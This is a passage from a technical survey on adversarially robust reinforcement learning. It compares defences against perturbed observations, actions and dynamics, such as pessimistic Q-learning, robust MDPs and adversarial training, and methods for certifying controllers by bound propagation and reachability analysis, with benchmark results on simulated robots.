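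That alternative trains the policy and the adversary in turn, so that the policy always faces an adversary adapted to its current weaknesses. It also gives the policy a memory, because a fixed adversary makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities and the best policies generally use past observations. In the grid, a controller with only eight memory states almost cancelled the adversary's effect, but that controller was the solution for one known adversary that could not adapt.

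For the robots, they used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained 21 policies with each method, attacked each policy with hundreds of adversaries, and reported the one with the median result.

| Training | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, strongest attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 | 636 | 5,687 | −872 |
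| PPO with memory | 3,060 | 784 | 5,696 | −513 |
| Regularized | 3,705 | 1,076 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Alternating | 2,559 | 976 | 4,894 | 33 |
| Alternating with memory | 3,487 | 1,224 | 5,612 | 716 |
| Alternating with memory, regularized | 3,291 | 1,772 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory alone helped little. Combining all three methods worked best, as one would expect if networks and decisions are separate sources of weakness.

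### Memory and pessimistic decisions

Memory can also be an explicit set of possible true states. Suppose the cart's sensor error is at most 0.2 m and the first reading is 1.2 m. The cart is then between 1.0 and 1.4 m from the mark, and after a move of −0.6 m it is between 0.4 and 0.8 m. If the next reading is 0.3 m, the cart must also be between 0.1 and 0.5 m, which leaves only 0.4 to 0.5 m. But if the error stays at +0.2 m, the next reading is 0.6 m, which doesn't narrow the range of 0.4 to 0.8 m. Remembering past readings therefore helps against errors that vary, but not against the constant errors that harm the cart most.

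In 2024 Sun and Zheng used sets of possible true states in pessimistic Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and then picks the action with the highest estimate for the observed state. The pessimistic rule finds each action's lowest estimate across all the possible true states, then picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. Sun and Zheng applied this rule both when learning Q and when using it to choose actions.

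Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested which of the two uses provides the protection. Their main test is a 5 × 5 grid where each step gives a reward of −1, a gold cell +10 and a bomb cell −10, and episodes last at most 1,000 steps. The adversary can show the policy its true cell or a neighbouring one. They learned Q in different ways, combined each result with both decision rules, and repeated everything with 500 random seeds. The last column shows the worst result for each seed across 21 learned adversaries and the no-attack case, averaged over seeds.

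| How the agent learned Q | Decision rule | Reward without attack | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary update, attacked data | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary update, attacked data | Pessimistic | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic update, attacked data | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic update, attacked data | Pessimistic | −687 | −744 |

Most of the protection came from the pessimistic decision rule. Switching to it improved the worst result on 89.6% of seeds for the pessimistically learned Q and on 76.4% for the other Q. Learning from attacked data without changing the rule hardly helped.

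On this grid, though, full pessimism did almost as much harm as the attacks it was meant to guard against. With no attack, the fully pessimistic agent ran out of time in about 70% of episodes, and on 268 of the 500 seeds it performed worse than under any attack. Even with correct observations, it considered 3.6 cells possible on average, which often made every route look too close to the bomb. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that an error of one cell is too large for such a small map.

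The pessimistic rule did better on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. It was applied to an ordinary network without retraining and kept the maximum reward of 500 under random errors of up to 0.05 and under an attack that tried 32 random errors at each step. With the ordinary rule, the reward fell to 291 and 300, respectively. The pessimistic rule took about 34 times as long per decision, though still only about a millisecond. It also relied on the exact dynamics to track the possible states. In a small test with errors of up to 0.10 in the pole's sensors, the worst average reward was 140.

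An adversary can do more damage when it knows what is in the agent's memory. When Venkatesh and colleagues let the adversaries on the 5 × 5 grid see which cells the fully pessimistic agent still considered possible, the agent's average reward against them fell from −159 to −435. The worst adversary for a policy with memory must therefore know the contents of that memory as well as the true state. Testing without such adversaries can make the policy look more robust than it is.

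### How many attackers are enough

The result of an attack also depends on how well the tester has tuned it. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained policies with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of one learned adversary that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence were mostly different from the strongest 5% against another. A tester who reuses settings that worked against an old defence may therefore overestimate how robust a new one is. Their main comparison used 2,328 learned attackers per policy, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

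Their own defence avoids training an adversary. It estimates the reward under attack from ordinary training episodes:

1. Convex relaxation gives the range of average commands that an adversary could cause at each step.
2. Within that range, the method assumes the lowest probability for each action that turned out better than expected, and the highest for each that turned out worse.
3. It divides each assumed probability by the one with which the policy actually chose the action, and multiplies these ratios over successive steps.
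4. The product serves as the episode's weight in an average of the rewards.

This is importance sampling, which uses data from one policy to estimate the performance of another. Multiplying the ratios accounts for how attacks accumulate, whereas Zhang and colleagues' regularizer treats each step separately. But the weights can become extreme. If an attack makes every chosen action 10% less likely, an episode's weight after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and a few unusual episodes can dominate the average. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode and increase ε gradually during training. The resulting estimate guides training but does not certify the finished policy.

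On Hopper, the paper's own policy had a worst reward of 1,569 across all attackers, compared with 1,129 for the policy trained with its version of Zhang and colleagues' regularizer. Without an attack, however, the paper's policy earned less, at 2,600 compared with 3,555. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the regularized policy's reward fell from 6,129 to 401 under attack, while the paper's own policy fell from 4,627 to 2,155. In 2021, a regularized Walker2d policy had kept 2,908 under the strongest attack. The larger number of attackers may explain part of the difference between 2,908 and 401, but the simulator version and the implementation had also changed.

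Andam and colleagues also averaged the reward over a group of the most harmful attackers instead of taking only the worst one. On Walker2d, their method had the higher average when this group was the worst 2% or less, and the regularized policy had the higher average for larger groups. An average may be the better measure if the designer expects ordinary attackers. A worst-case claim depends on the lowest reward any attacker could cause, and testing even 2,328 attackers gives only an upper limit on that reward.

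### One budget for every state

Most of these experiments use the same ε in every state, although an error can do far more harm in some states than in others. An error of 0.2 m matters little when the cart is 1 m from the mark, but at 0.125 m it can keep the cart out of the goal set.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge to make the same point about training. In open terrain, a policy can recover from large errors, so small ones teach it little. On the bridge, equally large errors can make crossing impossible for any policy, leaving nothing to learn. If another route exists, large errors near the bridge usefully teach the policy to avoid it, but if the bridge is the only way across, the errors have to be smaller there.

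One solution is to limit the damage an attack can do instead of the size of the error. In each state, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn the best reward possible under the strongest attack, plus at least a chosen fraction of the difference between that reward and the best reward without an attack. If the best reward is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, a fraction of 0.6 means the policy must still be able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. This permits large errors in open terrain but only small ones on a bridge.

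The best achievable rewards are unknown for a robot, so the method estimates them using a slowly updated copy of the policy being trained. A network predicts the reward for 40 error sizes, and the method finds the largest size that meets the condition. It then draws the actual size at random, mostly below that limit, so that the network's training also covers a wide range of attacks.

Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, starting from a fully trained policy. Policies trained with one constant error size did well at that size but worse at much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes gave broader protection. Policies trained with the new method at a fraction of 0.6 earned more reward than those trained with random sizes across the whole range, including without an attack. The tests covered one robot, with three training runs per setting,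 and used gradient-based attacks rather than learned adversaries.

Adapting the error size in this way is useful for training, but it cannot define B(s) for a guarantee, because a real sensor does not become more accurate when the robot reaches a bridge. For a guarantee, B(s) must contain every error the sensor can make in state s, even if no policy could then cross the bridge safely.

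## Errors in the action and in the system's dynamics

A system with exact sensors can still go off course because of a slipping wheel, a gust of wind or a wrongly estimated mass. In the models in this section, the policy observes the true state, and the error is in the action or the dynamics.

### Replaced and mixed actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two models in which an adversary interferes with the action. In both, a parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the policy's action with probability α. If π̄ is the adversary's policy, the system executes an action drawn from

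(1 − α)π(a|s) + απ̄(a|s).

In the second, the system always executes a weighted average of the policy's action a and the adversary's action ā:

(1 − α)a + αā.

Tessler and colleagues associate replacement with abrupt events, such as someone pushing a robot, and mixing with lasting faults, such as a constant force or an incorrect estimate of the robot's mass. A robot that is heavier than expected moves as if something were pushing against it.

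The two models affect the cart differently. Suppose it can move at most 1 m per step and α = 0.1. Under replacement, it reaches its goal with probability 1, because five undisturbed steps in a row are enough from anywhere within 2 m, and from farther out it moves inwards with probability 0.9 at each step. Under mixing, the next position is 0.55s + 0.1ā, so an adversary that always pushes outwards can keep the cart about 0.22 m from the mark forever. The results are reversed if the cart must instead stay within 1 m of the mark at all times. The first replaced action can move it outside that range, while under mixing it is never more than 0.65 m away after a step.

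The models also differ in which policies are optimal. Under replacement, Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal. The expected value of a step is (1 − α) times the value of the policy's action plus α times the value of the adversary's action. The policy affects only the first term, so it should pick the action with the highest value.

Under mixing, the best policy may have to be random. The proof uses a system with one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With α = 0.1, a policy that always picks 1 faces an adversary that picks −1, so the system executes 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. A policy that flips a coin between 1 and −1 earns at least 0.81 on average, because the adversary must choose before seeing the result of the flip. If it could see the result first, the reward would be 0.64 again.

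In their main experiment, Tessler and colleagues used a version of DDPG to train a policy network and an adversary network together on simulated robots. They tuned the settings on Hopper. Replacement worked best there with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the results of mixing changed unpredictably with the settings. They then tested the policies on other robots, changing the robots' masses and substituting random actions for some of the chosen ones. On most robots, both methods beat ordinary DDPG, even without disturbance. These tests did not measure the worst case, since neither a changed mass nor a random action is an optimized attack.

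The replacement method did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole on a cart. Tessler and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the adversary was too strong for the task. Replacing actions with probability α changes the policy's behaviour by at most α in total variation distance, so the previous section's bound on lost reward applies with D = α. Even at α = 0.1, with γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 92%. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also notes the close link between replacement and total variation.

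### Uncertain transition probabilities

Robust Markov decision processes put the error in the dynamics. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set P(s, a) of possible probabilities for the next state, and the adversary picks from this set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory independently. The best worst-case value satisfies

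V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

As in the previous section, this equation can be solved by repeatedly applying its right-hand side, and the best policy is deterministic and needs no memory. One way to build the sets from data is to count how often each transition occurred and keep all probabilities that fit the counts almost as well as the best estimate. For such sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the inner minimum can be found by searching over a single number, so robustness adds little computation.

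The equation is valid only if the sets are rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for any other. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example where the sets are not rectangular. From a start state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and both states lead back to the start. The adversary decides once, in advance, which action leads to which state. A memoryless policy can do no better than flip a coin, which earns 2.37 for γ = 0.9. A policy that remembers the first outcome picks the right action from then on and earns 4.29. In a rectangular version, the adversary could send both actions to the bad state, and every policy would earn 0.

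Rectangularity therefore makes the calculation possible by giving the adversary more freedom than the real fault may have. Grand-Clément shows that without it, even computing the worst-case reward of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Iyengar himself warns that the assumption is not always appropriate. A wrong mass is a typical problem, because the robot has the same mass in every state, but a rectangular set lets its mass change from one state to the next. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls such sets "quite conservative" for this reason and instead derives all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors.

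A weaker condition, called s-rectangularity in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024), requires the adversary's choices to be independent between states but allows its choices for different actions in the same state to be linked. Dynamic programming still works, but the best policy may be randomized. Mixed actions have this structure because the adversary picks one ā for the state before it knows which action the policy will draw.

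Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* compares an adversary that fixes the transition probabilities once with one that can change them at every step. With discounted rewards and unlimited time, the best worst-case value is the same for both. The guarantee therefore covers intermittent faults without becoming weaker, but a designer cannot improve it by arguing that the fault is constant unless the uncertainty set also links the transition probabilities of different states.

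### An adversary that applies forces

These calculations need a list of states, which a robot with continuous measurements does not have. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead trains a second network that receives the true state and applies forces to the simulated robot. The two networks learn in turn, as in the alternating method of the previous section.

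The adversary can apply forces directly instead of acting through the robot's motors. On Hopper, for example, it pushes the foot. It also learns to choose its push based on the system's state. When the pole is upright on a fast-moving cart, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would be less effective because the cart could slow down.

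Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task against an adversary and compared them with 50 from ordinary training. When tested without an adversary, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average reward on all four walking, hopping and swimming tasks. The best policies from each group differed less. On Walker2d, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,854 and the best ordinary one 5,418, while on Hopper they scored 3,590 and 3,614. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their reward when the robot's mass or the ground friction changed at test time, although training had used only one value of each.

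These last tests are based on treating a modelling error as an extra force. This is accurate at any single step, but a limit on the force alone can describe the error poorly. Suppose a wrong mass makes the cart move between 80% and 120% of the commanded distance. Each step then leaves it with at most 60% of its previous distance to the mark, so from 1 m it always arrives within five steps. Within 1 m of the mark, the error never exceeds 0.1 m, and it shrinks as the cart approaches. But a proof that assumes only the 0.1 m limit must also allow a constant error of 0.1 m, which would keep the cart about 0.2 m away forever.

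Alternating training is not guaranteed to find the best policy or the worst adversary. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) points out that the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive forces and unstable training. It restrains the adversary by using a ratio of cost to disturbance in the adversary's training objective, and leaves the policy's reward unchanged. Both papers start from older control theory that gives strong guarantees but is computationally feasible only for systems with few dimensions.

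### Why exact observations make the problem easier

When the policy sees the true state, it can choose its action separately in each state. The designer can therefore treat each state as a small game in which the policy and the adversary choose actions, and the outcome is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Dynamic programming solves all these games, updates the values and repeats. It produces a memoryless policy that is best from every starting state, although the policy may have to randomize its actions.

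False observations break this separation, because the same observation can come from several true states and the policy must respond to all of them the same way. This is why the previous section's three-state system had no policy that was best from every state. If an adversary in that system instead replaces the action with probability 0.1, the policy can move in S₁ and stay in S₂ and S₃. It then earns a reward of 1 in nine steps out of ten on average, for a value of 90 from every state. Against false observations, none of the policies in the table earned more than 66 from all three states.

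The advantage applies to the search for a good policy. Once a policy is trained, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process whether it perturbs measurements or actions. Action errors still often have fewer dimensions to search. Hopper, for example, has 11 measurements but only three motors.

### Turning observation errors into action errors

A policy's Lipschitz constant L connects the two problems. If an observation error δ is at most ε in size, the command changes by

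‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ ≤ Lε.

An observation error of up to ε changes the policy's action by at most Lε, and the system moves exactly as it would if the sensor were perfect and this change were an action error. A guarantee that holds for every action error up to Lε therefore also holds for every observation error up to ε. The conversion is exact for the cart, where an observation error of 0.2 m becomes an action error of 0.1 m.

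Converting an observation error into an action error can greatly overstate its effect when a policy is steep but its output is limited. Suppose the cart's command is −5 times the observed position, limited to 0.1 m in either direction. The Lipschitz constant is 5, so an observation error of 0.2 m becomes an action error of up to 1 m. But the observation error can change the actual command by at most 0.2 m. When the cart is more than 0.22 m from the mark, the error has no effect, because the command is at its limit for every allowed observation. The cart therefore always stays within 1 m of the mark. The conversion is still safe, because it can only overstate the danger, but the converted model cannot be used to prove this bound, since it allows an error that sends the cart from 1 m to 1.9 m in one step.

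A more precise conversion computes, for each state, the set of commands that the allowed observations can produce. This conversion is exact for a deterministic policy, but the exact set is hard to compute when the policy is a neural network. Methods such as convex relaxation give a larger set that contains it.

Conversion is harder during training because L changes with the policy. If the designer picks an action budget and trains against it, the resulting policy may have a larger L than expected, so that the budget no longer covers the sensor's errors. The designer must therefore limit L during training or check it afterwards.

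### Recent results for bounded action errors

The conversion leads to a model in which the adversary adds an error of at most ε to each component of the action. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train policies for this model without a separate adversary network. They estimate the value of an action, assuming the worst errors at all later steps, from

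Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. (If the policy is random, Q is averaged over its actions before taking the minimum.) They prove that repeated updates converge to the value under the worst adversary. In practice, neural networks estimate Q and a gradient search looks for the worst δ, so the proof does not carry over to the trained policies. Training balances this value against the ordinary one.

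The table shows their results for policies based on TD3, a successor to DDPG. For the method of Tessler and colleagues, each entry is the better of the replacement and mixing results.

| Robot | Training | No attack | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ordinary TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 719 |
| Ant | Tessler and colleagues | 705 | 439 | 56 |
| Ant | Nie and colleagues | 6,228 | 5,793 | 2,853 |
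| Walker2d | Ordinary TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 740 |
| Walker2d | Tessler and colleagues | 2,616 | 2,571 | 1,070 |
| Walker2d | Nie and colleagues | 4,725 | 4,713 | 1,172 |

As with observations, random errors did little harm to the ordinary policies here, but optimized errors of the same maximum size removed most of the reward. Nie and colleagues' method clearly helped on Ant, but on Walker2d its lead over the 2019 method under the strongest attack was well within the statistical uncertainty.

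When Nie and colleagues tested the 2019 method without an attack, it did worse than ordinary training on all four robots. This conflicts with the improvements that Tessler and colleagues reported, though the comparisons are not quite the same. The earlier experiments used DDPG as the baseline, and Nie and colleagues tuned their own method for each task.

All these rewards under attack are again only upper bounds on the worst-case reward. The action budgets are also small compared with the action changes that sensor errors can cause. Nie and colleagues trained with ε of at most 0.3. Even a proven guarantee for ε = 0.3 would cover the observation errors of 0.075 in the earlier Hopper tests only if the policy's Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm were at most 4.

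## Guarantees for every perturbation in a bounded set

A proof that no allowed error does harm must cover every observation in B(s). Bound propagation does this by passing the whole set through the policy network, layer by layer, and computing limits that the output cannot exceed.

### Passing a set through a network

A typical network layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function is ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

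Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. A weighted sum is highest when the inputs with positive weights are at their highest and those with negative weights are at their lowest. For example, if x and y both lie between 0 and 1, 2x − 3y lies between −3 and 2. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The final interval contains every possible output, but it may contain many impossible ones.

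For example, a network with two neurons might output ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 0.1), where s is between 0 and 0.2. The output equals s until s reaches 0.1 and then stays at 0.1, so its true range is [0, 0.1]. Interval propagation puts the first term in [0, 0.2] and the second in [0, 0.1], so it puts the difference in [−0.1, 0.2]. This range is too wide because interval propagation bounds the two terms separately, although both depend on the same s. An output of −0.1 would require s to be 0 in the first term and 0.2 in the second.

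Linear relaxation preserves this dependence by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. The first neuron's input is never negative, so its output is exactly s. The second neuron's input, z = s − 0.1, runs from −0.1 to 0.1, and its output lies between 0.5z and 0.5(z + 0.1), which equal 0.5s − 0.05 and 0.5s. Subtracting this output from s puts the network's output between 0.5s and 0.5s + 0.05, which is within [0, 0.15]. Using z as the lower line is also valid and gives the exact range, [0, 0.1]. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN search for the best lines.

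Another option is to split the range at s = 0.1. The second neuron outputs 0 below this point and z above it, so the linear bounds are exact in each part. However, a network with k neurons whose inputs can have either sign may need up to 2^k cases, and finding the exact range is NP-complete in general. According to Zhang and colleagues, interval propagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network. The relaxation they used takes a few times as much computation as running the network, and the tightest relaxations can take orders of magnitude more.

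### The action with the best guaranteed value

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used linear bounds to make a trained policy more cautious. Their method, CARRL, works with a network that estimates the Q-value of each action, and it requires no retraining. If the policy receives the observation o, the true state s lies in a box around o that extends εᵢ in each direction for measurement i. For each action, linear relaxation gives a lower bound on the Q-value of the form c·s + d. The lowest value of this bound in the box is

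Q_low(o, a) = c·o + d − Σᵢ |cᵢ|εᵢ,

and CARRL picks the action for which Q_low is highest. This is the pessimistic decision rule from the section on observation errors, applied to a continuous set of possible states but without a memory that could narrow the set. Each measurement has its own εᵢ because a robot's positions, angles and torques differ in units and accuracy.

If the bounds put the Q-value of one action between 0.2 and 0.9 and that of another between 0.4 and 0.7, CARRL picks the second because its lower bound is higher. No action's Q-value can exceed 0.9 in the true state, and the chosen action's is at least 0.4, so the choice is at most 0.5 worse than the best one. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) proves the general form of this certificate.

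The CartPole test of CARRL used a very small network with two layers of four neurons each. An attack of up to 0.075 on each measurement cut the ordinary policy's reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. CARRL took 0.68 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary policy.

In a second task, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. Larger values of ε reduced collisions, but above about 0.2 the reward fell sharply, and at 2.0 the vehicle drove away and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues partly attribute this to the network's Q-values, which may be wrong in the unusual situations that very cautious driving leads to. The looseness of the bounds mattered less, since for ε below 0.1 a slower method with tighter bounds picked the same action more than 99% of the time.

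The certificate applies to the network's output, not to the reward the vehicle will earn. Everett and colleagues state that their Q-values are a network's approximations, and they assume that training has found the correct values. Even correct Q-values would not guarantee the reward, because they are calculated for exact observations at all later steps. For example, the cart from the first section reaches its goal in three or four steps from anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 m if its sensor is exact. Its correct value in this range is therefore never below −4, but with a constant sensor error of −0.2 m the cart never reaches its goal.

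*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) addresses the assumption about later steps. It uses interval bounds to find every action that a perturbation could trigger, namely those whose highest possible Q-value exceeds the lowest possible Q-value of every other action. Another network then learns to predict the reward if the policy takes the worst of these actions at every step. This prediction accounts for later attacks, but it is a learned estimate, not a bound.

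### Steps that no attack can change

A weaker guarantee is that an attack cannot change the policy's action at a given step. To prove this for the preferred action a*, Zhang and colleagues compute an upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) for each other action a and all ŝ in B(s). If no bound is above zero, a* remains the preferred action. The action certification rate is the share of steps in an episode that pass this test.

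Results for the Atari game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, show how the rate differs from what a test under attack measures. The attack could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale.

| Training | Score without attack | Score under attack | Certified steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| Regularized, gradient search | 21 | 21 | 0% |
| Regularized, convex relaxation | 21 | 21 | 100% |

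A rate of zero can therefore mean either that attacks succeed or that the bounds are too loose to prove that they fail. The two regularized policies performed equally well under attack, but only one had been trained to keep the computed bounds small.

If every step of an episode is certified, an attacked episode is identical to the unattacked one and earns the same reward. If even one step is uncertified, an attack may change the action there and lead the system into states for which there are no certificates. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023), for example, measures the certification rate only on states from unattacked episodes. A rate of 99.9% over 1,000 steps leaves one uncertified step, and if the wrong action at that step ends the episode, the policy can lose almost all its reward.

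Zhang and colleagues point out that certifying the reward would then require trying every possible action at every uncertified step. With m possible actions at each of n such steps, there are mⁿ episodes to check, or about 3.5 billion for three actions and 20 steps. Even certifying 100% of steps covers only the starting conditions tested, and Pong starts from many different ones.

Errors can also stay within the assumed bound on most steps but exceed it at least once during an episode. For normally distributed sensor errors, Everett and colleagues suggest setting the bound ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors. If the errors are independent from step to step, the chance that even one measured quantity stays within this bound for 100 consecutive steps is below 1%.

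### Following every possible action

The number of episodes to check can be manageable if the horizon is short and most steps allow only one action. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses this approach for a simulated car in traffic. One network estimates the positions of other vehicles from an image, and a second uses these estimates to choose an action.

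1. For a given ε, the method bounds the estimated positions and finds every action that they could trigger.
2. It simulates each of these actions and repeats the first step from each resulting state, which produces a tree of possible situations.
3. If the tree contains no unsafe state, the car is safe against every perturbation up to ε for that number of steps.
4. The method then tries a larger ε and adds only the new branches.

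Wu and colleagues certify safety instead of reward because they expect attacks to be rare, and avoiding a crash during an attack matters more than driving efficiently. Certifying safety also avoids the problem with learned Q-values, because the simulator determines whether the car has collided or come within one distance unit of another vehicle. The second network's Q-values still determine which actions are possible.

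The certificates covered 5, 10 and 15 steps. At 15 steps, the method had to examine fewer than one in 100,000 of the situations in the full tree. Policies trained without attacks, or with a basic form of adversarial training, received no meaningful certificate. Training both the decisions and the position estimates to withstand perturbations gave the best balance of reward and certified safety.

The certificate requires a known starting state and a simulator that predicts the next state exactly, without randomness. It also covers only the steps checked, so a car certified for 15 steps may still crash at the 16th.

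### Enclosing every trajectory

A policy with continuous commands has infinitely many possible actions at each step, so reachability analysis tracks a set containing every state the system could be in. At each step, it enlarges this set by the possible observation errors, bounds the policy's possible commands, and computes a set containing every possible next state. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, no allowed sequence of errors can cause a violation. If one of them lies entirely inside the goal set, the system is guaranteed to reach the goal.

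The difficulty is that each set usually includes some impossible states, and the next step starts from all of them. Suppose the cart starts at exactly 1 m, with observation errors of up to 0.05 m. As the first section showed, it always reaches its goal within five steps. Now suppose the analysis bounds the command over the whole set of positions and then adds it to the position as if the two were unrelated. If the set extends w to either side of its centre, the next one extends

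w + 0.5(w + 0.05) = 1.5w + 0.025,

whereas the true range extends only 0.5w + 0.025. If the cart keeps running after it enters the goal set, the two develop as follows.

| Step | Centre (m) | True range (m) | Computed range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | ±0.025 | ±0.025 |
| 5 | 0.031 | ±0.048 | ±0.33 |
| 10 | 0.001 | ±0.050 | ±2.8 |

After five steps, the true range is inside the goal set, but the computed range extends far beyond it. The cause is the same as in the two-neuron network. The analysis ignores that a cart farther from the mark also receives a larger command back towards it. Linear bounds solve the problem here because they put the command between −0.5s − 0.025 and −0.5s + 0.025, which puts the next position between 0.5s − 0.025 and 0.5s + 0.025.

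In most systems, some of the excess remains. If the true set rotates or bends, fitting a new box around it at every step adds states at the corners that the system cannot reach, which is known as the wrapping effect. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) reduces the excess by bounding many steps in a single computation, so that fewer dependencies are lost. Splitting the set of starting states into smaller pieces also helps, but both methods require more computation.

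### Working backwards from the unsafe region

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid the accumulation by working backwards in time on a grid of states. Each state x receives a value, which is the closest that the worst allowed errors can bring the system to the unsafe region in the remaining time. Written for discrete steps, the calculation is

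V_k(x) = min{ l(x), min over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of V_{k+1}(f(x, π(x + e))) }.

Here l(x) is the signed distance to the unsafe region, negative inside the region. The calculation starts at the last step with V = l, and a starting state is safe if its value at the first step is positive. The equation resembles the worst-adversary equation in the section on observation errors, but uses the closest approach to the unsafe region instead of the total reward. In continuous time, it becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

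Each grid point is a single state, so only the observation error has to pass through the policy, and overestimation does not build up from step to step. For a neural network, Lin, Pinto and Bansal use α,β-CROWN to bound the possible commands at each grid point and let the adversary choose any command within these bounds. This can make a safe state look unsafe but not the reverse. But the grid solution is a numerical approximation, so a strict proof would also need to bound the error between grid points.

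The first example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering command. The error limits cover a chosen share of the network's measured errors on images from a flight simulator. The aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. Each calculation used about a million grid points and took at most two seconds. At 99.7% coverage, the original formula was no longer safe, but the method found other settings that were.

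Limits that cover 99.68% of individual errors may still not cover every error in a run. If the camera delivered ten images per second with independent errors, all 200 errors in a run would stay within the limits only about 53% of the time. An error outside the limits need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies once one occurs.

The second example is a rover that avoids obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. The controller is a neural network trained to imitate a planning algorithm rather than by reinforcement learning, but the method depends only on the network's outputs. Bounding the network on a grid of 100 million points, covering three state variables and five seconds of time, took about 30 minutes, and the backward calculation took another 20 seconds. The results also show how long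 the rover can safely drive before it needs its lights.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal also tested the original planner randomly, with 10,000 simulated runs from each grid state, but the random tests missed many of the unsafe states that their method found.

In a simpler rover task, they compared their method with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that propagates sets. Both methods computed the set of starting states from which a collision could not be ruled out. NNV 2.0's set was 1.86 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. A more precise NNV 2.0 setting, which did not fit a new box at every step, reduced the ratio at one second from 2.38 to 2.04 but became impractical for longer horizons.

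### Sizes of networks and systems

The rover network in this comparison had two layers of 128 neurons. Nath and colleagues estimate that set-based reachability can give guarantees for networks of up to a few hundred neurons. They use motion planners with millions of parameters and do not verify them directly. The planner proposes a path, and a separate network of at most 100 neurons steers the robot along it. They verify this small network for a fixed path. One of their systems is a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables. The guarantee covers bounded disturbances and a range of starting states, but not errors in the observations.

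The number of state variables is the main limit on grid methods. With 100 points per variable, a grid over the rover's three variables has a million points at each time, and a grid over 12 variables would have 10²⁴.

Single-step bounds work for much larger networks, including image-based ones for Atari games, because they don't require a model of the system's dynamics. Linear bounds can also check networks that serve as barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a system cannot enter an unsafe region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses linear bounds to verify larger networks than earlier solver-based methods could.

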